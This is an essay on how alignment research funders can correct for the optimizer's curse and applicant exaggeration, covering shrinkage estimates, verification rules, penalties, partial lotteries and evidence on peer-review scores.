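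*Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), written for the charity evaluator GiveWell by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, uses beer ratings as an example. The website BeerAdvocate rated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. Three five-star reviews would give a beer a score of 3.97, and a hundred would give it 4.88.

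A funder has no count of reviews, so it needs another way to decide how much weight a claim deserves. Suppose that each claim is the sum of the project's true value, the average inflation and some noise. The funder then needs four numbers:

- *b*, the average inflation in claims of this kind, which it can estimate from past predictions
- *m*, the average true value of comparable projects
- *t*, the standard deviation of their true values, or how much such projects really differ
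- *s*, the standard deviation of the noise, which covers every other error in the claim

The corrected value is:

*m* + [*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)] × (claim − *b* − *m*)

The derivation starts by subtracting *b* from the claim, which leaves the true value plus an error that averages zero. If the result is 25 points above *m*, some of that gap reflects a better project and some is error. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the two variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so claims have a variance of *t*² + *s*². Real differences between projects account for *t*² of this. On average, the real part of any gap is therefore the fraction *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²), and the funder keeps that fraction and discards the rest.

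The funder keeps the whole gap if claims contain no noise, but if the noise is much larger than the real differences, it keeps almost none of the gap and its estimate is close to *m*. The formula is exact when true values and errors both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Otherwise, it is the best rule that keeps a fixed share of the gap.

This correction removes the curse because the corrected value is the average true value of projects in the class that would make the same claim. A funder that picks the proposal with the highest corrected value will, on average, get the value it expects, however many proposals compete, but only if its four numbers are right.

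The idea is easy to overlook. The statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues published a similar correction a year after Smith and Winkler. In a blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), Gelman reports that his group's paper has received three citations in twenty years.

### Correcting the claims of A, B and C

Suppose the funder with $10 million applies this discount in a new round. Teams working on agendas A, B and C again ask for $5 million each, so it can afford two. Team A still claims a 60% chance of a success worth 100 points, an expected value of 60. Team B has raised its claimed expected value to 70. Team C claims a 15% chance of a success worth 500 points, an expected value of 75. From its records, the funder estimates that such claims are 15 points too high on average, so *b* is 15. These numbers, like those in the table, are invented.

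| Agenda | Claim | Class average *m* | Spread of true values *t* | Noise *s* | Share of the gap kept | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 32.5 |
| B | 70 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20% | 27 |
| C | 75 | 10 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 35 |

Teams A and B do the same class of experimental work, where the average chance of success is 20 percent. Outsiders can inspect A's results, but B has only a few pilot runs, so its claim is twice as noisy. After the funder subtracts the inflation, A's claim falls to 45 percent. The funder keeps half of the 25-point gap between that figure and the class average, which gives an estimate of 32.5 percent. B claimed a higher chance than A, and its claim falls to 55 percent, but the funder keeps only a fifth of the 35-point gap because the claim is noisier. B's estimate is therefore 27 percent, lower than A's.

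Team C's class has a lower average, because most theoretical projects achieve little, and a wider spread, because a few achieve a great deal. So although C's claim is the noisiest of the three, C keeps half of the 50-point gap between its claim and the class average, and ends with the highest estimate, 35.

Now suppose the funder has no records on theoretical agendas and borrows A's spread of 10. It then keeps only 14% of C's gap, and C falls from 35 to 16.9, well behind the other two. C falls because the funder assumed that theoretical projects differ from one another as little as experimental ones do, not because anyone found a flaw in its proposal.

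*Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) explains that analysts who test changes to online products usually pool all their past experiments and calculate one average and one spread. This works well when the experiments are similar and poorly when they aren't. An alignment funder that pools its past grants will mostly be pooling grants for popular agendas, so the resulting average and spread may not suit less popular ones.

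With the other numbers unchanged, C ranks first if its spread is above about 23 and makes the top two if it is above about 18. No funder can measure the spread of an unfamiliar class that precisely, so it makes sense to calculate the ranking for several spreads and see where it changes. If C loses its place only at the smallest spreads, the committee can discuss whether theoretical agendas really differ so little, a question that people who know the field can debate.

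But the funder also needs a reason to assume a wide spread. If the funder assumes one for everything unfamiliar, any strange proposal with a high estimate will rank above solid work. A good reason would be that a few past projects in the class turned out to be very valuable, while a lack of records is a weak reason.

Subtracting a fixed 15 points is also crude. A success for C is worth five times as much as one for A, so the subtraction takes 15 percentage points off A's chance of success but only three off C's. If applicants tend to multiply their chances rather than add to them, the funder can apply the same formula to the logarithms of the values.

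### The dispute over priors

Karnofsky's 2011 essay addressed donors who multiply several rough guesses and treat the result as an expected value. One example was the argument that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones, because the stakes are so high that any imaginable chance of success would be enough. Karnofsky thought such a rough estimate should barely change a donor's opinion. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics, which gives the formula above without the inflation term.

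The essay also rejects flat discounts, such as multiplying every optimistic estimate by 10%. The right discount depends on how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far the estimate is from the prior. For instance, a funder that halved all three claims in the running example would still rank B above A.

Even so, Karnofsky thought donors usually shouldn't run the calculation, because they can rarely say which class a charity belongs to and how that class performs. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for adding ten average reviews rather than one or a hundred. Karnofsky believed that the site had once added more, and that when it cut the number, little-known beers with high ratings overtook the mainstream ones at the top of the list. The ranking of neglected research agendas would likewise depend on how heavily donors discount their claims.

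David Barry, commenting under the essay, calculated how much the assumed spread in cost-effectiveness matters for charities. Barry assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved described a charity in the top 5%. A middling charity would then spend about $4,500 per life if one standard deviation is a factor of ten, but $260 if it is a factor of about 1.8. Two donors who accept the same evidence could therefore differ by a factor of 17 in their estimates of what a middling charity spends to save a life.

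Christian Smith, formerly the lead analyst on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models, went further in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith accepts the correction for organisations that have plenty of records of their expectations and results. Most philanthropists have no such records, so they make up a prior, and Smith thinks not knowing something is different from having a probability distribution over it. When Smith tries to estimate the probability that anyone will develop whole-brain emulation (a working computer copy of a brain) within a lifetime, the first guess is 1 in 10,000, the next is 1 in 100, and the compromise is 1 in 1,000. Putting such a number into a formula makes the answer look more solid than it is. This is a "wrong-way reduction", which replaces a hard problem with an easy procedure that requires something nobody has.

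One reply is that a funder who refuses to state a prior still relies on one. Taking claims at face value gives the same result as assuming that true values have an unlimited spread, since the funder then doesn't adjust claims toward the average. Ignoring claims gives the same result as assuming that they are pure noise. Both assumptions are less plausible than a rough guess in between.

Christian Smith's suggestions include favouring options that look good under several different models and asking experts who think differently from one another. These are sensible, but they don't escape the optimizer's curse. A funder that picks the proposals that look good under the most models will tend to pick some whose faults happen not to show up in any of them.

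Karnofsky had already offered a different answer, arguing that people's intuitions draw on many comparisons at once and can serve as a prior even when nobody can write it down. Christian Smith replies that a prior nobody can write down is ordinary careful judgment, and that calling it Bayesian gives it unearned authority. In practice, their positions are close. Karnofsky also put more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

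The objection is strongest when a funder treats the corrected values as measurements. C's 2.5-point lead over A (35 to 32.5) depends entirely on a guessed spread, so it means very little. B's drop below A is easier to defend, because both belong to the same class and the funder only has to judge that B's evidence is much weaker. The formula is more useful to an alignment funder for finding which assumption a decision depends on than for producing a final ranking.

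GiveWell adjusts the separate inputs to its estimates rather than applying the formula to the final figures, according to its researcher Adam Salisbury. Long-term follow-ups of one trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their income as adults by 10%. Nobody had replicated the result, and it seemed implausibly large, so GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect. It counts 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements on deaths, and applies almost no discount to the evidence for preventive malaria drugs because the trials were good. Salisbury argues that people have better intuitions about a single input, such as the effect of deworming on income, than about a final cost-effectiveness figure.

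Staff who adjust the inputs to an estimate can miss one. Salisbury found that GiveWell had been using noisy laboratory tests to estimate how much mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide reduced the value of bed nets. The estimated reduction was 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, a difference that was probably mostly noise and may have steered money away from Chad. GiveWell also can't tell whether 13% is the right figure for deworming, because nobody observes the true effect.

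Noah Haber proposed that GiveWell rank programmes by a deliberately low estimate, such as the value that a programme has an 80% chance of exceeding. Salisbury replied that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, because the inputs already include a discount. It would penalise Team C twice too. After shrinkage, A has an 80% chance of exceeding a value of about 27, C about 20 and B about 19. C would therefore drop from first place to nearly tied for last, although it has the highest expected value.

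### Long shots and very large successes

Karnofsky appeared to argue the opposite in a 2016 essay introducing Open Philanthropy's policy of hits-based giving. He wrote that the organization was open to funding work more than 90% likely to fail, because a few enormous successes may account for most of the good that philanthropy does. For example, the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops helped to start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky also argued that strong evidence is expensive to produce, so a funder that insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already paid to explore and will rule out most neglected approaches.

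The two essays are more compatible than they look, because a risky project is different from an unreliable estimate. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, treats a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as equally good as one that would certainly prevent 500. If the 10% is well founded, shrinkage does not discount the riskier grant, because *s* measures the error in the estimate, not the variation in outcomes. Likewise, Team C's own estimate that it has an 85% chance of failing is not alone a reason to discount it.

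In practice, however, an estimate that a long shot has a 10% chance of success is seldom well founded. The 2016 essay also suggests judging a project's importance partly by how much good it would do if it fully achieved its goals, which is hard to check. Coefficient's current policy is more cautious. Its staff suspect that their models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic", and they consider this a practical reason to prefer lower-risk grants in some cases.

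If a few successes are worth far more than the rest, the formula also discounts the largest claims too heavily. Under a normal distribution with an average of 10 and a spread of 25, a project worth 200 points is practically impossible, so a claim of 200 must be mostly error. But in a class that occasionally produces enormous successes, a project with that claim might well be one of them.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, split the users in each of 1,026 online experiments by one product team into two halves. They picked the 168 experiments whose effect stood out in one half and measured the effect again in the other. Small effects were much smaller there, but the largest were almost unchanged. A normal distribution of true effects doesn't fit these results, because the discount it implies grows in proportion to the claim. A Laplace distribution,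 which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, fits better because its discount levels off at √2 × *s*² / *t*.

For a project like C, with an average of 10 and both spread and noise at 25, that ceiling is about 35 points:

| Claim after subtracting inflation | Corrected value, normal | Corrected value, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 33 |
| 110 | 60 | 75 |
| 210 | 110 | 175 |

A funder that believes in hits should therefore be slightly harsher than the formula on moderately good claims and much gentler on outstanding ones.

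Discounting very large claims only lightly is safe if enormous errors are rarer than enormous successes, but not otherwise. That condition is plausible for an experiment with millions of users, but much less so for a grant proposal, where the applicant can write down any value for success. Even in online experiments, some large effects need a heavy discount. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) analyzes 61 online experiments in which the four largest effects hardly shrank, but two other large ones shrank enough to change rank because their estimates were extremely noisy.

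Karnofsky's 2011 essay considers the extreme case of a stranger who demands money and threatens unimaginable harm if refused. Suppose that a typical action is worth 0, with a spread of 1, and that someone claims another is worth *X*. If the claim is so rough that its error is also about *X*, the corrected value is *X* / (*X*² + 1). A more extravagant claim is therefore worth less, with a claim of 10 worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 worth about 0.001.

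Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that donors should adjust their estimates but thought bell-shaped priors were wrong for cases like this. Karnofsky replied that most of the argument didn't depend on the shape. But Ord's point matters for long shots, because the shape of the prior determines whether donors should discount a huge claim slightly or almost entirely.

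The choice between the two discounts should depend on how hard the evidence would be to produce if the claim were false. If Team C has proved a difficult lemma and outsiders have checked the proof, the funder should apply the gentler discount to a large claim that rests on it. If Team C merely raises the value of success from 500 points to 5,000 in its next draft, the funder should also raise its estimate of the noise.

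### The penalty on candour

So far the funder has treated inflation as fixed, but applicants adjust their claims to the way the funder discounts them. Suppose another team has the same project as Team A but honestly claims 45. The funder subtracts the usual 15, compares the remaining 30 with the class average of 20, keeps half of the gap and arrives at 25. Team A, which claimed 60, gets 32.5. The other team loses 7.5 points by being honest, enough to put it behind B.

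Each extra point this team claims would add half a point to its corrected value, so it has good reason to claim 60 as well next time. If other teams do the same, average inflation rises, the funder raises *b*, and teams that still state their chances honestly lose even more.

If all applicants exaggerated by the same amount, the funder could subtract that amount, and the only harm would be to trust. Frankel and Kartik (2019) note in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that decisions can also stay accurate if better candidates find it easier to inflate their numbers, because the ranking stays the same. Decisions suffer when applicants differ in how willing or able they are to exaggerate for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, because a high claim may then reflect either a good project or an applicant who exaggerates more.

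Frankel and Kartik show that a decision-maker in this position should commit to giving the data less weight than will seem right afterwards. In their illustration, the weight would be 1 if nobody manipulated the data. When people do, a decision-maker who keeps updating the weight settles at 0.7. Committing to about 0.6 makes decisions more accurate, because people gain less from manipulation and so do less of it, which leaves the data more informative. The improved data would then justify a weight of 0.75, but a decision-maker who is tempted to raise the weight will soon be back at 0.7.

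For projects like A's, the gain could be small. If half of the noise variance comes from differences in how much applicants exaggerate, and they exaggerate in proportion to the weight their claims receive, the best share to keep is about 44% instead of 50%. This change reduces the average squared error by only about 3%, and the honest team's loss falls from 7.5 points to 5.8. A lower weight also moves every proposal's estimate closer to the average of its class, which hurts an outstanding proposal from a class with a poor record, such as C's.

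The commitment also needs a funder big enough to change how applicants write their proposals. Applicants who send similar proposals to several funders won't make more modest claims just because one small fund has announced a lower weight. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving is better placed to try it.

A more direct remedy is to set a separate discount for each kind of claim. The medical investigators described earlier overstated their chances of finishing on time far more than their chances of a good main result. A funder with similar records could discount claims about results only slightly and largely ignore timetables. Candid applicants would then be penalized much less on the claims that matter most, though they would still be penalized somewhat. Applicants who learned the discounts could also shift their exaggeration to the claims discounted least.

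The funder does better still by making its own estimate from facts that the applicant supplies. It asks Team A how many times the team has tried its method, on which models, how often it failed and whether anyone else has run the code, instead of asking how likely the method is to work. Suppose the funder estimates 45 from these answers, with no inflation to subtract and noise of only 5. The corrected value is then 40, because the funder can keep 80% of the gap. The honest team would also get 40 for the same facts, and both teams would do better than they did by making claims. Karnofsky made a related point in 2011, that if donors take estimates at face value, a charity gains nothing by disclosing details that might count against it. A funder that discounts less when it can check more gives applicants a reason to be open.

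Questioning applicants takes the grantmaker's time, so a funder could save it for proposals near the cut-off, where a better estimate might change the decision. Applicants can also leave out awkward facts, so the questions have to be specific. "List every run, including failures" is harder to evade than "describe your preliminary results". A team like C has no runs to list, so the funder needs to ask what it has proved, which obstacles it knows about and what finding would make it give up. A form that covers only experiments will make C look as if it has no evidence.

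Funders could also ask for ranges instead of single figures. A team that puts its chance of success between 30% and 90% shows the funder how noisy its estimate is, which a single figure of 60% would not. But if wide ranges bring heavier discounts, applicants will learn to give narrow ones, and candid applicants will again lose money. GiveWell avoids this because its own staff set the ranges. For a distribution of bed nets in Uganda, their best guess was that the money would do 18 times as much good as giving it away in cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27 times. An alignment funder can likewise have the grantmaker set the range that goes into the formula, and use the applicant's range to decide what to ask about.

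## Selection rules that make exaggeration less profitable

Applicants adjust their claims to whatever discount the funder applies, so a funder may do better with a selection rule under which applicants gain little by exaggerating. Economists have worked out several such rules, most of which sometimes require the funder to choose by lottery.

If a funder gives one grant to whoever claims the highest value, every applicant claims the maximum, as Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) show in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*. An honest applicant with a weak project has almost no chance, because someone else will nearly always have a better one, so this applicant exaggerates. Applicants with middling projects then lose unless they exaggerate too, and eventually even those with the best projects must do the same. The claims are then identical, so the funder in effect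 picks at random. Punishing a dishonest winner afterwards doesn't prevent this if the punishment takes only part of the grant's value, because keeping the rest is still better than having almost no chance of a grant.

### Checking the strongest claim

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a funder that can check claims before paying. They assume that each applicant knows how valuable its project would be to the funder, and wants the grant regardless. A check costs the funder something and reveals everything the applicant knows. The best rule for a single grant works like this:

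1. The funder chooses a default winner and announces a threshold.
2. The applicants state what their projects are worth.
3. If nobody except the default winner claims to pass the threshold, the default winner gets the grant without a check.
4. Otherwise the funder checks the highest claim, after allowing for the cost of checking, and pays only if the claim holds up. If it doesn't, the grant goes to someone else.

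When all applicants look equally promising beforehand, the funder can choose the default winner at random. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, because an inflated claim high enough to win triggers a check, and the default winner gets the grant whenever the other claims are low, whatever it claims about itself.

The threshold depends on the cost of a check, *c*. It is the value *t*\* that solves

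average of max(*t*, *t*\*) − average of *t* = *c*

where *t* is the unknown value of the default winner's project. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 points and every check costs the same, the threshold is √(200*c*). A funder whose checks cost 2 points should check any top claim above 20, and one whose checks cost 8 points should check only above 40. At a cost of 50 points, checking is never worthwhile.

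The most promising applicant is not always the best default winner. Suppose the funder has one $5 million grant left and uses the corrected values from the earlier example, 32.5 points for Team A and 35 for Team C. The standard deviations of these estimates are about 7 and 18 points. If checking either team costs 2 points (another invented figure), A is the default winner under the formula. C might be worth far more or far less than 35, so a check on C is more likely to be useful. C can still win if it claims more than about 31 points, claims more than A, and passes the check.

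If few people understood C's theory and checking it cost more than about 8 points, C would become the default winner instead. Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge that this gives every applicant a reason to become harder to check, and suggest changing the rule where applicants can affect the cost of checking. For example, an alignment funder could refuse default status to a team that won't share its code. Ben-Porath and colleagues also warn that a default winner may look like favouritism, so a funder may prefer to treat everyone alike, even at some loss.

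The funder can check fewer claims if a team caught lying loses more than the grant. If being caught would also harm the team by as much as the grant is worth, the funder needs to check only half as many.

### What a check can establish in alignment research

For an experimental agenda, an engineer could rerun the pilot from the team's code to see whether the result depended on a lucky run. Reading the code and logs may also show failures that the team left out. For a theoretical agenda, an expert who thinks it is mistaken could question the team about known obstacles and ask them to defend each step of a proof. The funder could also pay for a short trial on a problem it chooses. A $50,000 trial would add 1% to the cost of a $5 million grant.

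All these checks reveal what the applicant knows, but the applicant may know very little about whether the agenda will work. If Team A sincerely believes its 60% estimate, questioning will only confirm that it does, so the funder still has to make its own forecast from the facts it has checked.

A funder can't check some claims at all. Team C can show an outsider its proof of a lemma, but it can't show that success would be worth 500 points. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a funder cannot get applicants to report uncheckable information honestly if that information affects who wins. The funder should therefore ignore C's claim about the value of success and make its own estimate based on what it could check.

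Checks can also be wrong. The rule remains close to the best one when the errors are small. If a check is pure noise, it is worthless, and the funder should pick the applicant with the highest expected value. Most checks in alignment probably fall in between, where the theory gives less guidance. Carnehl and colleagues also point out that when applicants are unsure how good their own projects are, one whose project does badly in a check can claim not to have known.

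In a model by Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, a funder combines a cheap, unreliable first review with a thorough check. When there is only one applicant, the best procedure is to reveal the result of the first review and allow an appeal. The applicant gets the grant if the first review is good enough or if the thorough check supports the appeal. A right of appeal could matter a great deal to a team like C, which a hurried reviewer may mark down for being unfamiliar.

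### Penalties after the grant

A funder that can't check applicants' claims before awarding grants may still learn the truth later. Suppose that exaggerating raises an applicant's chance of a grant to 40%, and that the funder catches half of the exaggerators who win and imposes a penalty worth 60% of the grant. An exaggerator who wins then loses 30% of the grant's value on average (0.5 × 0.6) and keeps 70%. Exaggerating is therefore worth 28% of a grant (0.40 × 0.70), so applicants with weaker projects will be honest only if they have at least a 28% chance of winning when they are.

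In general, if a dishonest winner loses a fraction *c* of the grant's value on average, the rule has to satisfy

chance for the weakest honest applicant ≥ (1 − *c*) × chance for the strongest

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk derive the best rule under this constraint. When there are enough applicants, the funder asks each one only whether its project meets a certain standard. It shortlists everyone who says yes and a random fraction of those who say no, then draws the winner from the shortlist. If the shortlist is empty, it draws from all the applicants. In the example, this amounts to giving ten lottery tickets to everyone who claims to meet the standard and seven to everyone else. With only a few applicants and heavy penalties, the funder can do better by ranking claims within a limited range.

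Seven tickets against ten is not much of an advantage for the better projects. If project values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and at least ten applicants compete, the formula gives these results:

| Average share of the grant's value that a dishonest winner loses | Expected value of the winning project |
|---|---|
| None (a plain lottery) | 50 |
| 30% | 54 |
| 60% | 61 |
| 90% | 76 |

A funder that could check claims beforehand for 2 points each would net about 89 points from ten such applicants. An accurate check that uses few points is far more useful than a moderate penalty.

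The constraint is also severe in a crowded competition such as AISI's, with 60 grants for about 800 applications. If half the applicants had strong projects and dishonest winners lost 30%, the funder could give strong applicants at most an 8.8% chance of winning and would have to give weak ones a 6.2% chance.

Penalties suit cases where a lie leaves clear evidence. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk mention a vendor that the US Agency for International Development debarred after it tampered with more than 55,000 food baskets for Syria. An inspector can detect tampering by opening a basket, but a funder can't tell from a failed alignment project whether its team lied. An alignment funder should therefore penalise only false statements of fact, such as hiding failed runs, and not failure itself. It will probably catch far fewer than half of those who exaggerate, which brings the rule even closer to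 a plain lottery.

### Raising the bar when exaggeration is costly

The discussion so far has assumed that an applicant who exaggerates loses nothing unless the funder finds out. In practice, exaggerating can take time and money and put the applicant's reputation at risk. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study tests that people can cheat by spending resources or taking risks, such as the emissions tests that carmakers passed by installing software that made engines run cleaner under test conditions.

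Suppose a funder wants every project worth at least 50 points and no others, and each 10 points of inflation costs an applicant a quarter of the grant's value (invented figures). The funder should set the bar at 90, because at 50, projects worth little more than 10 would inflate their way over it. With the bar at 90, a team whose project is worth slightly less than 50 would have to spend more than the whole grant to reach it, so the team gives up. A team with a project worth 60 spends three-quarters of the grant's value on inflation and still comes out ahead. The funder gets exactly the projects it wanted because better projects need less inflation, and so less spending, to reach the bar.

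Now suppose inflating a score by 10 points costs only a tenth of the grant's value, and scores stop at 100. Even if the bar is set at 100, a team whose project deserves just under 50 can reach it by spending half the grant's value. The funder can discourage that only by giving the team about a 50% chance of funding if it stays honest. A project that deserves 20 needs a 20% chance. If inflation is cheaper still, the funder must also reject some of the highest-scoring applications at random, to make reaching the bar less attractive. If inflation is free, the funder learns nothing from the score unless it can detect the manipulation.

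AI has made persuasive writing very easy to produce, so requiring proposals to sound convincing will no longer keep weak projects out. An independent replication or a proof that outsiders have checked is much harder to fake. Detection helps most when faking is easy, and Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the funder should lower the value of a result in proportion to the manipulation it detects. For instance, if a rerun of Team A's pilot gives a somewhat worse result than the proposal reported, the funder can discount the evidence slightly instead of rejecting it.

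The high bar is still wasteful. Perez-Richet and Skreta look for the rule that is best for the decision-maker and do not count what applicants spend on exaggeration. An alignment funder should count it, because the researchers who spend months polishing an application are the people the funder wants working on alignment. The high bar also rejects good teams that refuse to exaggerate.

### Drawing lots near the cut-off

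In a strict ranking, an application that scores 70 may win while one that scores 69 gets nothing. Both teams have good reason to put a lot of effort into gaining a point or two, even though such a small difference is almost no evidence of which project is better. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) analyses this kind of competition for a funder that cares about both choosing the best projects and the applicants' welfare. It finds that for any range of scores, the funder should either rank applicants strictly and accept the inflation, or randomise enough to remove the incentive to inflate completely, rather than only reduce it.

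If the number of grants grows with the number of applicants, the funder should randomise around the cut-off. Suppose faking each extra point of score costs an applicant 5% of the grant's value. The chance of a grant can then rise by 5 percentage points per point, from zero at 60 to certainty at 80, and nobody gains by inflating their score. The funder will sometimes choose a project that scored 68 over one that scored 72, but this loses little because the two projects are similar.

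If very many applicants compete for one grant, the funder should draw lots among the very best. These applicants are nearly equal in quality and would work hardest to outdo one another under a strict ranking.

A funder has much less reason to randomise if it ignores the time applicants spend applying. Carnehl and colleagues cite a survey in which astronomers spent an average of 116 hours on an application. At that rate, AISI's 800 applications would have taken about 50 working years.

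### Making rejected applicants wait

A funder can also discourage weak applications by making rejected applicants wait before trying again. In two of its grant schemes, the European Research Council bars researchers it rejects early in the evaluation from reapplying for two years.

*Temporary exclusion in repeated contests* (Azrieli, 2024) models researchers who each have one new idea per round and a funder whose reviews sometimes err. Without exclusion, nearly everyone applies for a large enough grant, however weak their idea. A fixed application fee has less effect as grants grow. Applicants lose more by missing a round when the grant is larger, so if winning is valuable enough, people with weak ideas wait for better ones rather than risk a one-round exclusion.

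Banning researchers from applying for a time tends to move money from both the best and the worst ideas towards middling ones, because some researchers will have their best ideas while they are banned. Long bans backfire badly because they leave so few researchers eligible that almost all of them apply and win.

Azrieli also assumes that a researcher's next idea is unrelated to the last one, which doesn't fit alignment research well. A team like C may work on one agenda for years, so making it wait a year won't give it a new agenda and may force it to close. Azrieli finds similar results if the funder excludes only applicants with very low scores. This rule is safer for C, as long as low scores reflect bad work and not a reviewer's unfamiliarity with the theory.

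### Results from real partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, the funder accepts the clear winners, rejects the clear losers and chooses among the rest at random. Some funders use a simpler version and choose at random among all applications that meet a minimum standard. Most of these funders adopted lotteries to save reviewers time or reduce bias, so their results provide little direct evidence about exaggeration, but they show how applicants respond.

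New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. A survey of its applicants, published in 2020, found that 63% accepted a lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% supported one for other kinds of grant. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties, according to SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias*. A tie-breaker affects few decisions, so it probably has little effect on who applies.

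The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany introduced a lottery in 2017 for "Experiment!", a programme of small grants for risky ideas. A jury first screened the proposals, and the foundation then chose some of the winners by lot. Two evaluators, Dagmar Simon and Martina Röbbecke, interviewed grantees and compared grants made before and after the change. According to the foundation, they concluded that the method particularly suits programmes for groundbreaking research, and that it can make grantees more diverse and reduce the risk of bias.

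The clearest figures come from the British Academy, which gives grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022 its experts have judged only whether each application passes a quality threshold, and grants are awarded by random draw among those that do (British Academy, *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial*, 2023). After four rounds, non-white researchers' share of applications had risen from 25% to 35%, and their share of grants from 19% to 34%, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*. These figures imply that a non-white applicant's chance of success rose from about 70% of a white applicant's to about 96%.

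This compares the years before and after the change, so something else could have caused part of the difference. Still, a draw treats everyone past the threshold equally, so one would expect a narrower gap if the old ranking had favoured white applicants.

Another German programme drew lots before reviewing anything. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) found that submissions from women rose by 10% and funded projects led by women rose by 23%, compared with an earlier procedure. The estimated economic cost was 68% lower than that of ordinary single-stage peer review. About half the applicants preferred drawing lots first to a conventional procedure. The saving is attractive for alignment funders because grantmakers are scarce. But a funder that draws lots first may discard the best application without reading it, which is a serious loss if only a few teams in the world can do the work.

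### Do lotteries attract weaker applicants?

The main objection to these rules is that less accurate selection attracts weaker applications. Carnehl and colleagues explain the argument with a model by Adda and Ottaviani. Suppose applying takes effort worth a tenth of the grant. A researcher with a weak project won't apply if careful review gives it a 5% chance of funding, but will if a lottery raises the chance to 20%. As more such researchers apply, average quality falls. Applications to the British Academy rose after it introduced a lottery, but that doesn't show that the new applicants were weaker.

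This is a particular problem for the rule with penalties. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk assume a fixed set of applicants, but a 28% chance of a $5 million grant is worth $1.4 million. Many people with hopeless projects would apply for that chance and honestly describe their projects as weak.

Defenders of lotteries usually reply that a funder can set a minimum standard and draw lots only among the applications that meet it. Reviewers often disagree so much about applications near the cut-off that chance already plays a large part in the decision, so an open lottery there may add little noise. Excluding the worst-scoring applicants from the next round would also deter people from applying on the off chance of winning. These arguments justify a lottery for a narrow band of applications, but not for hundreds of proposals that a reviewer could easily tell apart.

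A different objection is that applicants can improve their projects as well as their prose. Carnehl and colleagues discuss a model by Augias and Perez-Richet in which extra effort makes the project itself better. In that model, a funder that wants only exceptional projects does best by setting a firm bar, without a lottery, above the level it would be satisfied with, and applicants work to reach it.

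Which argument applies depends on what applicants put the extra effort into. A strict ranking is useful if tougher competition would lead Team A to test its method on a larger model, but a lottery wastes less effort if A would only rewrite its introduction. An alignment funder could use both by ranking proposals strictly on replicated results and checked proofs, then drawing lots among those that differ only in how convincing they sound.

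The funder also has to stick to the rule. After a draw, its staff will be tempted to fund a favourite that lost, and once applicants expect that, they have a reason to seek the staff's favour. Applicants who lose a draw also don't learn how to improve, and DORA (2025), an initiative to reform how institutions assess research, lists this lack of feedback among the weaknesses of a pure lottery. Funders can reduce that problem by telling applicants whether they passed the threshold and why.

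Grant size also matters. The British Academy awards many grants of £10,000, so good and bad luck largely cancel out, but a funder making only two grants of $5 million can't rely on that.

### What happens to neglected approaches

A lottery helps a neglected approach that reviewers find acceptable but unexciting. Suppose reviewers give Team C a score of 65 and Team A a score of 75. With a strict cut-off at 70, C gets nothing. If the chance of funding instead rises steadily from zero at a score of 60 to 100% at 80, C has a 25% chance and A has a 75% chance. The lottery is an improvement only if reviewers tend to underrate proposals like C's, because every other proposal that scores 65 gets the same 25% chance.

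If reviewers give C a 55 because they don't recognise the approach, C never enters the draw. A threshold for checking can exclude C in the same way if the funder bases it on how familiar the plan looks. To give C a real chance, the funder has to set a minimum standard that a theoretical team can meet, such as a correct proof of a preliminary result, and pay for someone able to check it.

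## Choosing reviewers and combining their scores

Checks, thresholds and partial lotteries all need somebody who can tell a good proposal from a merely confident one. Funders usually ask other researchers, who are most likely to know that a promised result is already known or that a method has already failed. Most of the evidence on how well researchers judge proposals comes from medicine, where funders have kept reviewers' scores for decades.

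### How well scores predict results

The most favourable evidence for panel scores covers more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Economists compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and controlled for each investigator's publications, earlier grants and institution. Grants scored one standard deviation worse still had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents building on the work, so the panels had noticed something in the proposals that a CV would not have shown. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* also cites these figures.

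That advantage nearly disappears among good proposals. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) used the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, the range in which the NIH really has to choose. Within that range, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% earned no citations.

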